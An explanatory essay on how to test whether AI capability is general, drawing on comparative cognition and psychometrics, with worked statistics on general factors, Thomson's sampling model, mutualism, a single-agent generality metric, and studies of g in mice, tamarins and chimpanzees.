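# Testing whether AI capability is general: methods and lessons from animal cognition research

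## What "general" can mean for an animal or a machine

Comparative psychology, or comparative cognition, is the experimental study of behaviour and cognition across species. Its researchers have spent more than a century testing subjects that cannot explain their answers, from chimpanzees to cuttlefish. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) now face a question these researchers know well. If a system does well on many different tests, what can we conclude about it beyond its performance on those tests?

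The two fields collect evidence in much the same way. A comparative psychologist may give a group of animals a test battery, a fixed set of different tests such as finding hidden food and choosing the larger of two amounts. AI researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for scoring and comparing models. Most of the models now at issue are language models. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes their basic training. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate program then adjusts the strengths of the connections in the model's network to make the actual next word more probable. GPT-3, an early example, had about 175 billion of these strengths. Developers train current models further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

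On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a language model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, but added, "I think we're there." He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, soon announced that AGI had arrived as well. A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had given a particular definition, test or threshold of evidence. Without one, nobody can say what result would count against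 the claim.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a system general may be making any of four claims. They may mean that it does many different things (breadth), that a single ability underlies the things it does (common cause), that it copes with tasks unlike those it has met before (transfer), or that its abilities are organised like those of a human mind (humanlikeness). All four are true of an ordinary adult, which may be why people discussing intelligence easily move from one to another, but an animal or machine can meet some of them without meeting the rest.

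The western scrub jay hides food in many places and returns for it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes research by Clayton and Dickinson in which the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and when. They avoided searching for perishable food, such as worms, once it was no longer fresh. This memory is outstanding, but the experiments tested it only for finding hidden food, so they do not support a claim of breadth. They also cannot test for a common cause, which would require scores on several kinds of task. Whether they show transfer depends on how new a task has to be. Jays deal with new caches all the time, but a different experiment would be needed to find out whether they can use the same memory for something other than food. As for the humanlike claim, the ability resembles human episodic memory, the recollection of particular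 past events, and researchers cautiously call it "episodic-like". The experiments show what the jay keeps track of, but not whether recalling a cache is anything like a person's experience of recalling a meal.

A machine could have a separate routine for each of a thousand tasks, and a switchboard that recognises the task and starts the right routine. It would have greater breadth than any animal. But it would have no significant common ability, since an engineer could delete the chess routine without affecting the translation routine. It could not do a new task, because it would have no routine for it. Nor would it be humanlike, even if its builder tuned every routine until the scores matched those of an average person.

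Scores on the thousand tasks would not reveal any of this. Only a task that the builder had not provided for would, and to choose one the tester has to know what the builder did provide for. That is hard with language models because their training text is so vast. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's account of a keynote lecture at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, describes two ways in which the text can inflate a score. The text may include the benchmark's own questions, which researchers call data contamination. Or the model may work out an answer from similar questions and answers, without the more general ability that the benchmark's designers had in mind, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati named approximate retrieval. A language model could still resemble the imagined machine with its thousand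 programs, because a single network could hold many separate routines.

The machine is a caricature of a view that people hold. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence*, AI companies define intelligence as something that can be broken into small tasks, while cognitive scientists think of it as much broader than solving tasks. A machine with enough routines would be generally intelligent by the companies' definition. That definition might be right for an employer with a known list of jobs to fill, but it is wrong for anybody who has to predict how the machine will handle tasks that aren't on the list.

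Breadth is hard to judge by counting abilities, because the count depends on who drew up the list. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, present evidence that current benchmarks are weighted heavily towards abilities that AI systems have already mastered. They consider cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and episodic memory, among other functions, to be largely unmeasured. A model can therefore look broad on standard benchmarks while lacking abilities that those benchmarks don't test.

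Proposed tests of AGI differ partly because they test different claims. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage list ten very different tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality, so theirs is a test of breadth. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, tests for humanlike behaviour. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a test of transfer. It puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the goal, work out how each environment behaves and plan its actions.

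Astra's scores support a claim of broad but uneven ability. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. These ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence of transfer to new environments of this kind, though ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. One model's scores also cannot establish that its abilities have a common cause, because the usual evidence for that is a general factor, a statistical dimension that researchers extract from the scores of many subjects. A system that needs fewer actions than people do may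 still be organised differently from them.

It also matters which system a claim is about. Within days of Brockman's statement, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, Astra then formalized and verified the proof. The AGI Society's report points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Pooling them produces something closer to the machine with a thousand routines.

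The distinctions also affect how limits on AI could be written. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems get, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such a limit is simplest to write if capability rises along one scale, as it roughly would if different abilities had a common cause. If abilities in mathematics, persuasion and computer intrusion can rise separately, regulators would need a limit for each.

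### Behaviour, mechanism and what a test measures

Claims about breadth concern behaviour, which an observer can record. Claims about common cause and humanlike organisation concern the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Claims about transfer involve both, because they predict behaviour in untested conditions, and the prediction is only as good as one's idea of the mechanism.

Comparative psychologists insist on the difference because "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms", as Michael Tomasello and Josep Call write in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, a bat's wing consists of lengthened fingers and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton, but both produce lift. The same may be true of memory. Cuttlefish appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when, much as scrub jays do with their caches,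 although the two lineages parted more than 550 million years ago. If both animals have episodic-like memory, it may have evolved twice and may work differently in each.

Researchers call an ability "functional" when they know the behaviour but not the mechanism. Adult meerkats, for example, give injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and do so less often as the pups grow. Most definitions of teaching require the teacher to represent what the pupil knows, but researchers can study "functional teaching" without settling whether meerkats do this. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (2025), an paper by Sunayana Rane and six co-authors for the machine-learning conference ICML, recommends the same practice for AI. A language model that passes tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs would be described as having a "functional theory of mind" until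 better evidence was available. The label avoids claiming more than the tests show, but it doesn't help predict whether an ability will transfer, since two systems with the same functional ability can behave differently when the task changes.

A test score records behaviour, and inferring an ability from it needs a justification. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The construct is the ability, such as analogical reasoning, and the test is valid to the extent that its scores predict that ability beyond the test's own items. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* gives the example of a timed sudoku. If speed at sudoku does not reflect what we mean by intelligence, the timed sudoku is a poor intelligence test, however precisely we measure the time.

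A test that is valid for one kind of subject may not be valid for another. A medical licensing exam covers only a small part of what a doctor needs, but this works for human candidates because those who know that part have usually acquired much of the rest along the way. A language model may have acquired the tested part differently. Mitchell argues that IQ tests and medical licensing exams, even where they work reasonably well for people, rest on assumptions that may fail for a system that can memorise far more than a person can. In Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, she also observes that beating humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them on the ability.

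As one illustration, she quotes a group of AI scholars who warned against concluding, from high scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that a system reasons about mathematics like a human expert. OpenAI has since turned its models from Olympiad problems to open research questions such as Navier–Stokes. The scholars' warning was still sound, because a claim of expert ability should be judged by how the models do on research questions of that kind, which Olympiad scores could not have shown.

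### The proposal to borrow from animal research

Several researchers have concluded that AI evaluators should learn from people who already test unfamiliar minds. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) called the prevailing methods fundamentally inadequate and pointed to the cognitive sciences, which have long assessed general intelligence in diverse species. The Animal-AI Testbed had already adapted experiments from comparative cognition in 2019, with 300 tasks for artificial agents in categories such as tool use and delayed gratification. A 2022 study compared agents of the time with children aged six to ten. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were better at tracking hidden objects and taking detours.

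Rane and colleagues made the fuller proposal in 2025, setting out five principles: design control conditions with an adversarial attitude, vary the test materials, study the kinds of failure, distinguish mechanism from behaviour, and fit the test to the subject. Mitchell's *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*, published in *AI Magazine* in 2026, gives a similar list. Its first principle concerns evaluators' tendency to see human qualities in whatever they test, and its last is to value negative results.

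Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, emphasize two opposite errors. Testers may credit a subject with an ability it lacks, as admirers of Clever Hans did when the horse seemed to do arithmetic. They may also deny a subject an ability it has, because the test made an unrelated demand it could not meet. Voudouris and colleagues base their proposal on what they call the cognition thesis, the idea that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if they are arranged in the right way. One can accept their advice on experiments without accepting the thesis, because controls are just as useful to someone who expects to find no cognition in a computer.

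A dispute about human infants that Mitchell recounts shows what the adversarial attitude involves. In 2007 a study reported that infants who watched a small puppet show preferred a shape that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it back down. The researchers took this as a preference for helpful behaviour. Five years later another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but not in the hindering one. In their tests, infants preferred the hinderer when the climber bounced only in the hindering scene, and split evenly when it bounced in both. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the altered scenes might have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

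Mitchell considers exchanges like this essential and finds them rare in AI evaluation. They are also slow. The argument over the puppets has run for seventeen years, while an AI model may be out of use within one or two. Evaluators can partly make up for this by rerunning a model thousands of times in an afternoon, which nobody can do with an infant.

The main objection to the proposal is that language models are the wrong sort of subject. They use so much data and computing power, and depend so heavily on language, that some people see little point in testing them with techniques designed for creatures without language. Rane and colleagues answer that comparative psychologists already study extremely diverse forms of intelligent behaviour and have still found experimental designs that work across them. Besides apes and birds, Voudouris and colleagues mention research on bees and octopuses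 and, in the past decade, on plants, bacteria and slime moulds.

This reply is a convincing defence of the methods, since it is sensible to check whether some other process could have produced a result, whether the subject is an animal or a machine. It is less convincing about how to interpret the results. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, so when they solve a problem in similar ways, a shared mechanism is a reasonable guess. A language model has no common ancestor with people, and it learned from what they wrote. That training alone could make its answers resemble theirs, whatever process produced them.

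Language models also pose complications that animals do not. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that they can explain, persuade and apologise in fluent language, and that a change in their instructions, tools or safety training may substantially alter their apparent psychology. It concludes that evaluators should adapt the principles of psychological measurement rather than simply replicate them. Rane and colleagues are confident that some of the animal methods will be useful for language models, but acknowledge that the results may be less interesting than they expect.

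## What a general factor is, and what it cannot show

People who believe that one ability underlies success on many tests usually cite a general factor as evidence. The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the scores in a battery of tests correlate positively, the positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises the pattern among the individuals of one population. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, describe the positive manifold as one of the most replicated findings about differences between people. They report that g typically explains around 40% of the variance (the usual measure of how widely scores differ) in human test performance.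 Whether 40% is a lot depends on how researchers calculate it.

### Computing the factor

Suppose that 100 chimpanzees each take five tests, and a researcher records the scores in a table with one row per animal and one column per test. The tests may have different maximum scores, so she rescales each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that every animal has the same rescaled score on both tests, and 0 means that the two sets of scores have no tendency to rise and fall together. She arranges the ten correlations in a five-by-five grid called the correlation matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself.

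A standard calculation on this matrix finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from animal to animal. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would make the sum vary more. This sum is the first principal component, and a test's loading is the correlation between its scores and that component. The five rescaled tests have a total variance of 5, so a component with a variance of 2 accounts for 40% of the total. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, follows the same steps with language models in place of animals and benchmarks in place of tests.

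The share is easy to work out when all the tests correlate equally. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, each test gets the same weight, and the component's variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. The 1 comes from a test's own variance and the rest from what it has in common with the k − 1 others. Dividing by the total variance, k, gives

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Correlation between every pair | 5 tests | 10 tests | 50 tests |
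|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.185 | 35% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.875 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

With five uncorrelated tests, the first component still accounts for 20% of the variance, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. At a correlation of 0.185 between tests, its share is 35%, which looks respectable beside the human figure, even though an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variance in its score on another. With 50 tests, the same correlation would give a share of 20%, no more than five uncorrelated tests give. A short battery can therefore make weak correlations look like a strong factor, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

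Real correlations are never all equal, but if r is their average, the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share, and the actual share is often close to it. In two groups of language models that Krakauer examined, average correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 among four benchmarks went with shares of 92% and 80%, almost exactly what the formula gives. In small samples, unrelated tests correlate a little by chance, which inflates the first component. Researchers can check for this by running the same calculation on random data of the same size, a method called parallel analysis. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), for example, the first component of a set of AI benchmarks had a variance of 9.53, while 95% of the random data sets gave a first component below 1.79.

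Factor analysis looks similar but starts from a hypothesis about where the scores came from. A principal component is just a sum of the scores, and so it includes things peculiar to each test and errors of measurement. The simplest factor model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) writes out for benchmark questions, keeps those apart:

score = (loading × g) + residual

The residuals of different tests do not correlate, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If every pair correlates at 0.185, each loading is the square root of 0.185, or 0.43, and g accounts for 18.5% of the variance however many tests there are. The component's 35% was nearly twice as high because it included variance that the tests did not share.

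Unlike a principal component, this model can be wrong. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, subtracting its effect should leave no correlations between them. Spearman's data came close to meeting this condition, but larger and more varied data sets did not, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and placing g above them in a hierarchy. Checking a model specified in advance is called confirmatory factor analysis, as opposed to exploratory factor analysis, which searches the data for factors. Shalizi considers a failed check decisive evidence against a model, but a passed check much weaker evidence for it, because very different causes can produce the same pattern of correlations.

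### From correlated scores to a single ability

The argument for a general ability starts from the observation that scores on all the tests correlate positively, so there is a general factor, and that this factor accounts for much of the variance. The argument then holds that something must be causing such widespread correlations, and that the best candidate is one ability that every individual has in some amount and uses in every test.

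Hardly anyone disputes that people's scores on different intelligence tests are positively correlated, though test makers help produce these correlations. Shalizi points out that psychologists validate a new intelligence test partly by showing that it correlates with established ones, so a test that measured an unrelated kind of intelligence would have trouble getting accepted. In one of his simulations, dropping the worst-fitting of five tests raised the general factor's share from 56% to 68%, even though the simulated test-takers hadn't changed.

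Any set of positively correlated measurements must, as a matter of algebra, have a leading factor on which all of them load positively, so finding one adds no information beyond the correlations. Even a factor that explains a large share of the variance is less informative than it seems. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five variables, with no underlying causes, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. When he allowed only correlations between 0 and 0.5, the average was still 29%.

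Something presumably causes the correlations in real data, but at least three possible explanations do not involve a general ability.

The oldest is the sampling model that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson began to develop in 1916. Thomson supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 processes and two tests each use 50 picked at random, the tests will share 25 on average. If a score is the sum of the processes behind it, half of what goes into one score also goes into the other, and the two correlate at about 0.5. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) derives from Thomson's assumptions that tests using proportions p₁ and p₂ of the processes have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). A test using 20 of the processes and another using 80 would therefore correlate at about 0.4. Nobody in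 this population has a general ability, because a person who is strong in one process is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another.

Shalizi tried a version with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities. In his first run, one factor described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test indicated that a second was unnecessary. Over a thousand repetitions, one factor described 29% on average. He concedes that the result is too neat, because real intelligence tests need more than one factor.

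Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two psychologists who studied g, raised other problems for sampling. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share many processes, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, although one would expect a general impairment if abilities shared processes. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that these findings are robust.

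Tredoux objects, more basically, that Thomson assumed what he set out to explain away. Any bond in Thomson's model can contribute to any test, so each bond is a small piece of general ability. This is a fair description of the model, but it matters whether the ability comes in pieces. Two people with the same total could have very different bonds, and a new task that depended on only a few bonds might be easy for one and hard for the other. If g were a single quantity, people with equal amounts of it would be equally likely to succeed at the new task, apart from differences in skills specific to it.

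In their process overlap theory, published in 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway build on Thomson's model by proposing what the processes are. Some serve a single domain, such as language or spatial reasoning. Others belong to executive attention, which includes keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests of every kind draw on these attention processes, though no single process is necessary for all tests. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but verbal strength cannot make up for poor attention. In the theory's equation, the chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of meeting its demands in each domain. Someone with a 90% chance of meeting an item's verbal demands and a 20% chance of meeting its attention demands has an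 18% chance of solving it. Weak attention therefore lowers scores on all sorts of tests.

To see whether this would produce g, Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes, 50 each for verbal, spatial and abstract reasoning and 50 for attention. An item on a verbal test used about 14 verbal processes and six attention processes, while an item on a reasoning test used about six reasoning processes and 14 attention processes. The scores fitted a hierarchy with g at the top and reasoning closest to it. Three simulated measures of attention each explained a separate part of g, but when the team reanalysed data from three studies of real people, only one measure did. They attribute the difference largely to problems with those studies' methods. They may be right, but for now the simulation gives stronger evidence that the theory could explain g than that it actually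 does.

In mutualism, tests need not share any processes at all. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child with a better short-term memory, for instance, can develop better strategies, and those strategies make the memory more efficient. They adapted their equations from ecology, where biologists use them for species that benefit from each other. Each ability grows until it settles at

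final level = its own limit + the help it gets from the other abilities

where the help is a weighted sum of the others' levels. In their main simulation, 1,000 people had 16 abilities, the limits were independent of one another, and every weight was 0.05. The final levels correlated at close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. The team also ran a version without any mutual help, in which each person's limits correlated at 0.5 as they would if a general factor set them. The results were very similar. Under mutualism, though, one person's high scores might come from unusually high limits in memory and another's from high limits in language.

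The mutualism model also fits some facts about development. Nancy Bayley (1949) found essentially no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and their performance at 18, but the correlation with performance at 18 rose as the children got older. Mutualism produces the same rise, because abilities take time to strengthen one another. Gilles Gignac has objected that g is stable from the age of three, when the model implies that correlations between abilities should still be low. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have replied that his main premise is mistaken. Learning one skill often helps only related skills, and not by much, but van der Maas and colleagues note that the model needs only weak and scattered interactions, some of which can be negative.

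To tell which explanation is right, researchers need evidence beyond the usual test scores, such as whether a person's other abilities change when training or injury changes one. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) found Thomson's model and Spearman's statistically indistinguishable, although the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Some versions of mutualism also yield exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model.

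Defenders of g also have evidence that it predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own. This makes g a useful summary, but a summary can predict outcomes without causing them. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because temperature causes them all, with an economic index, which only summarizes conditions that have their own causes. They complain that a century of research has produced no consensus on what g would be if it were a common cause like temperature. Kovacs and Conway accordingly treat IQ as an index in *What Is IQ?* (2019).

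### Why the factor describes a population

Even if a single cause lay behind the correlations, it would explain why individuals differ, but not necessarily how any of them works. The amount of training may explain why some people play chess better than others, but it explains little about how anyone chooses a move. The usual theory of g nevertheless treats a factor computed from differences between people as an ability inside each of them, as *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) observes.

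A general factor depends only on how the members of a population differ, so if they are all equally general or all equally narrow, it cannot show which. Suppose 50 companies each build the machine from the previous section, with a separate routine for each of a thousand tasks, and the richer companies make all their routines better. Scores on every pair of tasks will correlate strongly across the 50 machines, and a general factor will account for most of the variance, even though each machine is still a collection of unconnected routines. Now suppose there are 50 identical copies of an animal that solves everything with one ability. Their scores will differ only by chance error, so no general factor will appear.

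A general factor also depends on who is in the sample. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that anyone can add many copies of a specialised AI system to a data set, which may change the results so much that the other systems look like outliers. Even a strong factor does not guarantee that every member of the population is a generalist.

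### Scoring the generality of one agent

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure of generality that needs only one subject, which can be a person, an animal or a program. They call an agent fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty. An agent can meet this standard without being very capable, while a highly capable specialist fails it because it gets easy tasks wrong outside its specialty.

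The calculation starts with a difficulty for each task, such as the number of items to remember. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ(h):

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, M, gives more weight to successes at higher difficulties:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when all the successes lie at the easy end. The spread, S, measures how far the agent departs from that ideal, and generality is its reciprocal:

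S = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1/S

Take three agents facing tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For B, ψ is 0.5 throughout, so Ψ is 0.5 × 10 = 5, M is 0.5 × 50 = 25, and S is √(50 − 25) = 5. All three agents would get 50% on the whole test, but only A's successes and failures can be predicted from a task's difficulty. B could be an expert in half of the subjects and know nothing about the rest. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, so that A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1.

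They applied the measure to existing and new data on humans, animals and AI systems. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes, their average score was 0.31, and about 13% scored below 0, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so a conventional analysis would have found no dominant general factor, even though some individuals were very general.

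The clearest contrast between people and machines came from a test in which 48 humans and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions. They solved some difficult series of that kind and reached high capability, but they failed on simple series that followed another pattern. Most of the humans were more general. In a test of recognising objects in distorted images, humans again came first, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. The humans and macaques got more than 60% right at each of the lowest difficulties, which none of the networks did. On another benchmark, however, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

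The measure has been applied to animal memory in a test where ten rats had to tell new odours from ones they had already met, with up to 72 to remember. The rats' average generality was only 0.28. Most of them performed nearly as well with many odours as with few, and their errors did not cluster beyond any limit. Researchers often summarise such a test by the rat's span, the number of correct answers before its first mistake. A span would be misleading here, because it implies that memory works perfectly up to a limit and then fails.

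Capability and generality were mostly only weakly related, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign that more capable subjects were less general. Average generality is hard to compare across tests. Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans together scored 0.91 on a battery of primate tests, far above the people in the mazes. But the primate tests had no built-in scale of difficulty, so the team turned each score into a series of thresholds. An animal that passes a high threshold on a task has also passed all the lower ones, which pushes the result towards the pattern of agent A. The choice of difficulty scale also affected the correlation between capability and generality, which for 419 programs that classified iris flowers was −0.32 with one scale and 0.11 with another.

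The measure also cannot show whether an agent has one ability or many. The machine with a thousand routines would get a perfect score if its builder took every routine to the same level of difficulty, and a pocket calculator would do very well on a test consisting only of arithmetic. The measure can describe how uneven a single system's abilities are, provided that the tasks share a scale of difficulty. Such a scale is harder to construct for current language models, which attempt a far wider range of tasks than the mostly specialised programs in the 2021 study. GPT-6 Astra did far better on FrontierMath Tier 4 than on AutomationBench, but percentages from two benchmarks cannot be converted into a value for generality. A tester would first have to decide whether "easier" means easier for people or requiring less time and memory from any system, and then establish whether the AutomationBench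 tasks that Astra failed were easier than the mathematics it solved.

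## The search for a general factor in animals

A general factor describes a population, so researchers looking for one in animals first have to choose the population. They can give a test battery to many members of one species and check whether the individuals that do well on one test also do well on the others. The factor that summarises these differences between individuals is called g, as it is in people. Alternatively, researchers can compare species, using one figure per species for each test, and check whether the species that do well on one test also do well on the others. Burkart and colleagues call this species-level general factor G.

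Either factor can exist without the other. Suppose that lemurs average 2 out of 10 on both a memory test and a puzzle, macaques average 5 on both, and chimpanzees average 8 on both. The averages rise together, so there is a strong G. But within each species, the animals with the best memories may be no better than the rest at the puzzle, and then there is no g. If all three species instead averaged 5 on both tests, but the animals with better memories within each species were also better at the puzzle, there would be g without G.

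### Four combinations of evidence

Burkart and colleagues set out what each combination of findings could mean.

| | No g within species | g within species |
|---|---|---|
| **No G between species** | Separate, specialised abilities | Only a few of the species have g, or the species are so close in G that their specialities hide it |
| **G between species** | Specialised abilities that accumulate in some species, or studies too small to detect g | General intelligence, especially if outside checks support both factors |

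Some primate research has found G without g. Modules, which are mechanisms that each evolved to solve one kind of problem, could produce this result. If one species had a module for finding hidden food, a second had that module and one for using tools, and a third had both of these and one for deceiving rivals, the third species would do at least as well as the others on every test. G would appear although no species had a general ability. There would be no g, because all members of a species would have the same modules.

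Burkart and colleagues doubt this explanation. The modules would have to be nested in this way by chance, and a G that came from them should not correlate with brain size, but the G measured in primates does. They think it is more likely that the studies of individuals were too small to detect g.

Burkart and colleagues also describe how animals could have a general ability without showing g. Two chimpanzees may learn equally quickly, but if only one grew up using sticks as tools, it will do better on a tool test and no better on a memory test. When animals use the same general ability to acquire different skills, their scores on different tests need not correlate. The researchers therefore recommend testing animals with similar upbringings and leaving tool use out of the test battery.

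Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to say what evidence would count against a general ability. Ruben Arslan and three co-authors raised a related problem in a commentary published with the review. The review did not identify any group of animals in which researchers had looked for g with suitable methods and enough subjects but had not found it.

### Individuals of one species

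Mice have provided most of the evidence for g in animals. Louis Matzel and his colleagues developed a battery that tests how well mice learn to fear a signal, act in time to avoid something unpleasant, run a maze, tell odours apart, and find their way in a pool of water. Across the mouse studies that Burkart and colleagues reviewed, g generally explained 30–40% of the variance. In the largest, which pooled results from 241 mice, g explained 38%, and there was an additional factor for spatial tasks in a subsample.

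Burkart and colleagues note that this is similar to the human figure of about 40%. But the mouse correlations are clearly weaker than the human ones. The mouse battery has only five tasks, and by the formula in the previous section, a 38% share from five tasks implies an average correlation of at most about 0.23. Human intelligence tests usually have 11 to 17 parts, and with that many, a 40% share is consistent with an average correlation of about 0.35.

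The mouse researchers have been unusually careful to rule out other explanations for a general factor. A mouse might do well on every task because it is bold, fit or sharp-sighted. In 2006, Matzel's group took 21 further measures from 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Scores on g were unrelated to general activity, sensory and motor ability, or direct measures of fear, but mice with higher scores did explore more. Later experiments suggested that exploring more does not by itself raise g. An anti-anxiety drug and early exposure to a series of new environments each made mice explore more without improving their learning. According to Burkart and colleagues, nobody had made comparable checks in primates by 2017.

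In 2003, however, Charles Locurto's group tested 60 mice on a different battery and found no general factor. The first component explained 19.4% of the variance, though the analysis included control tasks that were not meant to measure cognition. In two further experiments, a factor appeared only after the group removed the control tasks. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) also object in *A Modular Mind?* that mouse batteries consist almost entirely of spatial tasks, which would correlate even if mice had only a general ability to find their way. This criticism is fair for some batteries but less so for Matzel's, which includes tasks involving odours and learned fear.

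Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, the experimenter hid food behind barrier A five times in a row and then, in full view, behind barrier B. The monkey had to resist going back to A. In another, it had to grab a raisin swinging on a cable tie. All 11 tasks loaded positively on a single factor, but not strongly. Loadings ranged from 0.25 for the swinging raisin to 0.54 for the two barriers, and the factor accounted for about 13% of the variance in an average task.

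To check that the factor was not due to chance, Banerjee and colleagues used it to predict which of two tamarins would do better on a given task. The predictions were right in 64.5% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. When they repeated the calculation on 10,000 sets of random data, only about 2% gave a higher success rate. So the factor is probably real, but a tamarin's general score doesn't help much in predicting how it will do on any one task.

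For chimpanzees, the main evidence comes from William Hopkins and colleagues (2014), who gave 99 animals 13 tasks covering space, quantity, tools and communication. Burkart and colleagues report that the first component passed parallel analysis, the comparison with random data, and that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in the chimpanzees' scores on it. The results were stable when the team retested 86 of the animals two years later. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something lasting in these animals, but it doesn't show that the results would replicate in other chimpanzees. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

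An earlier team had found no g in a different group of chimpanzees with most of the same tasks. The two teams analysed their data differently, which can affect whether g appears. Many researchers rotate their factors, redistributing the variance so that each factor relates mainly to a few tests. Rotation makes narrow factors easier to interpret, but it can divide a general factor's variance among them. Hopkins's data seemed to show g before rotation but not after.

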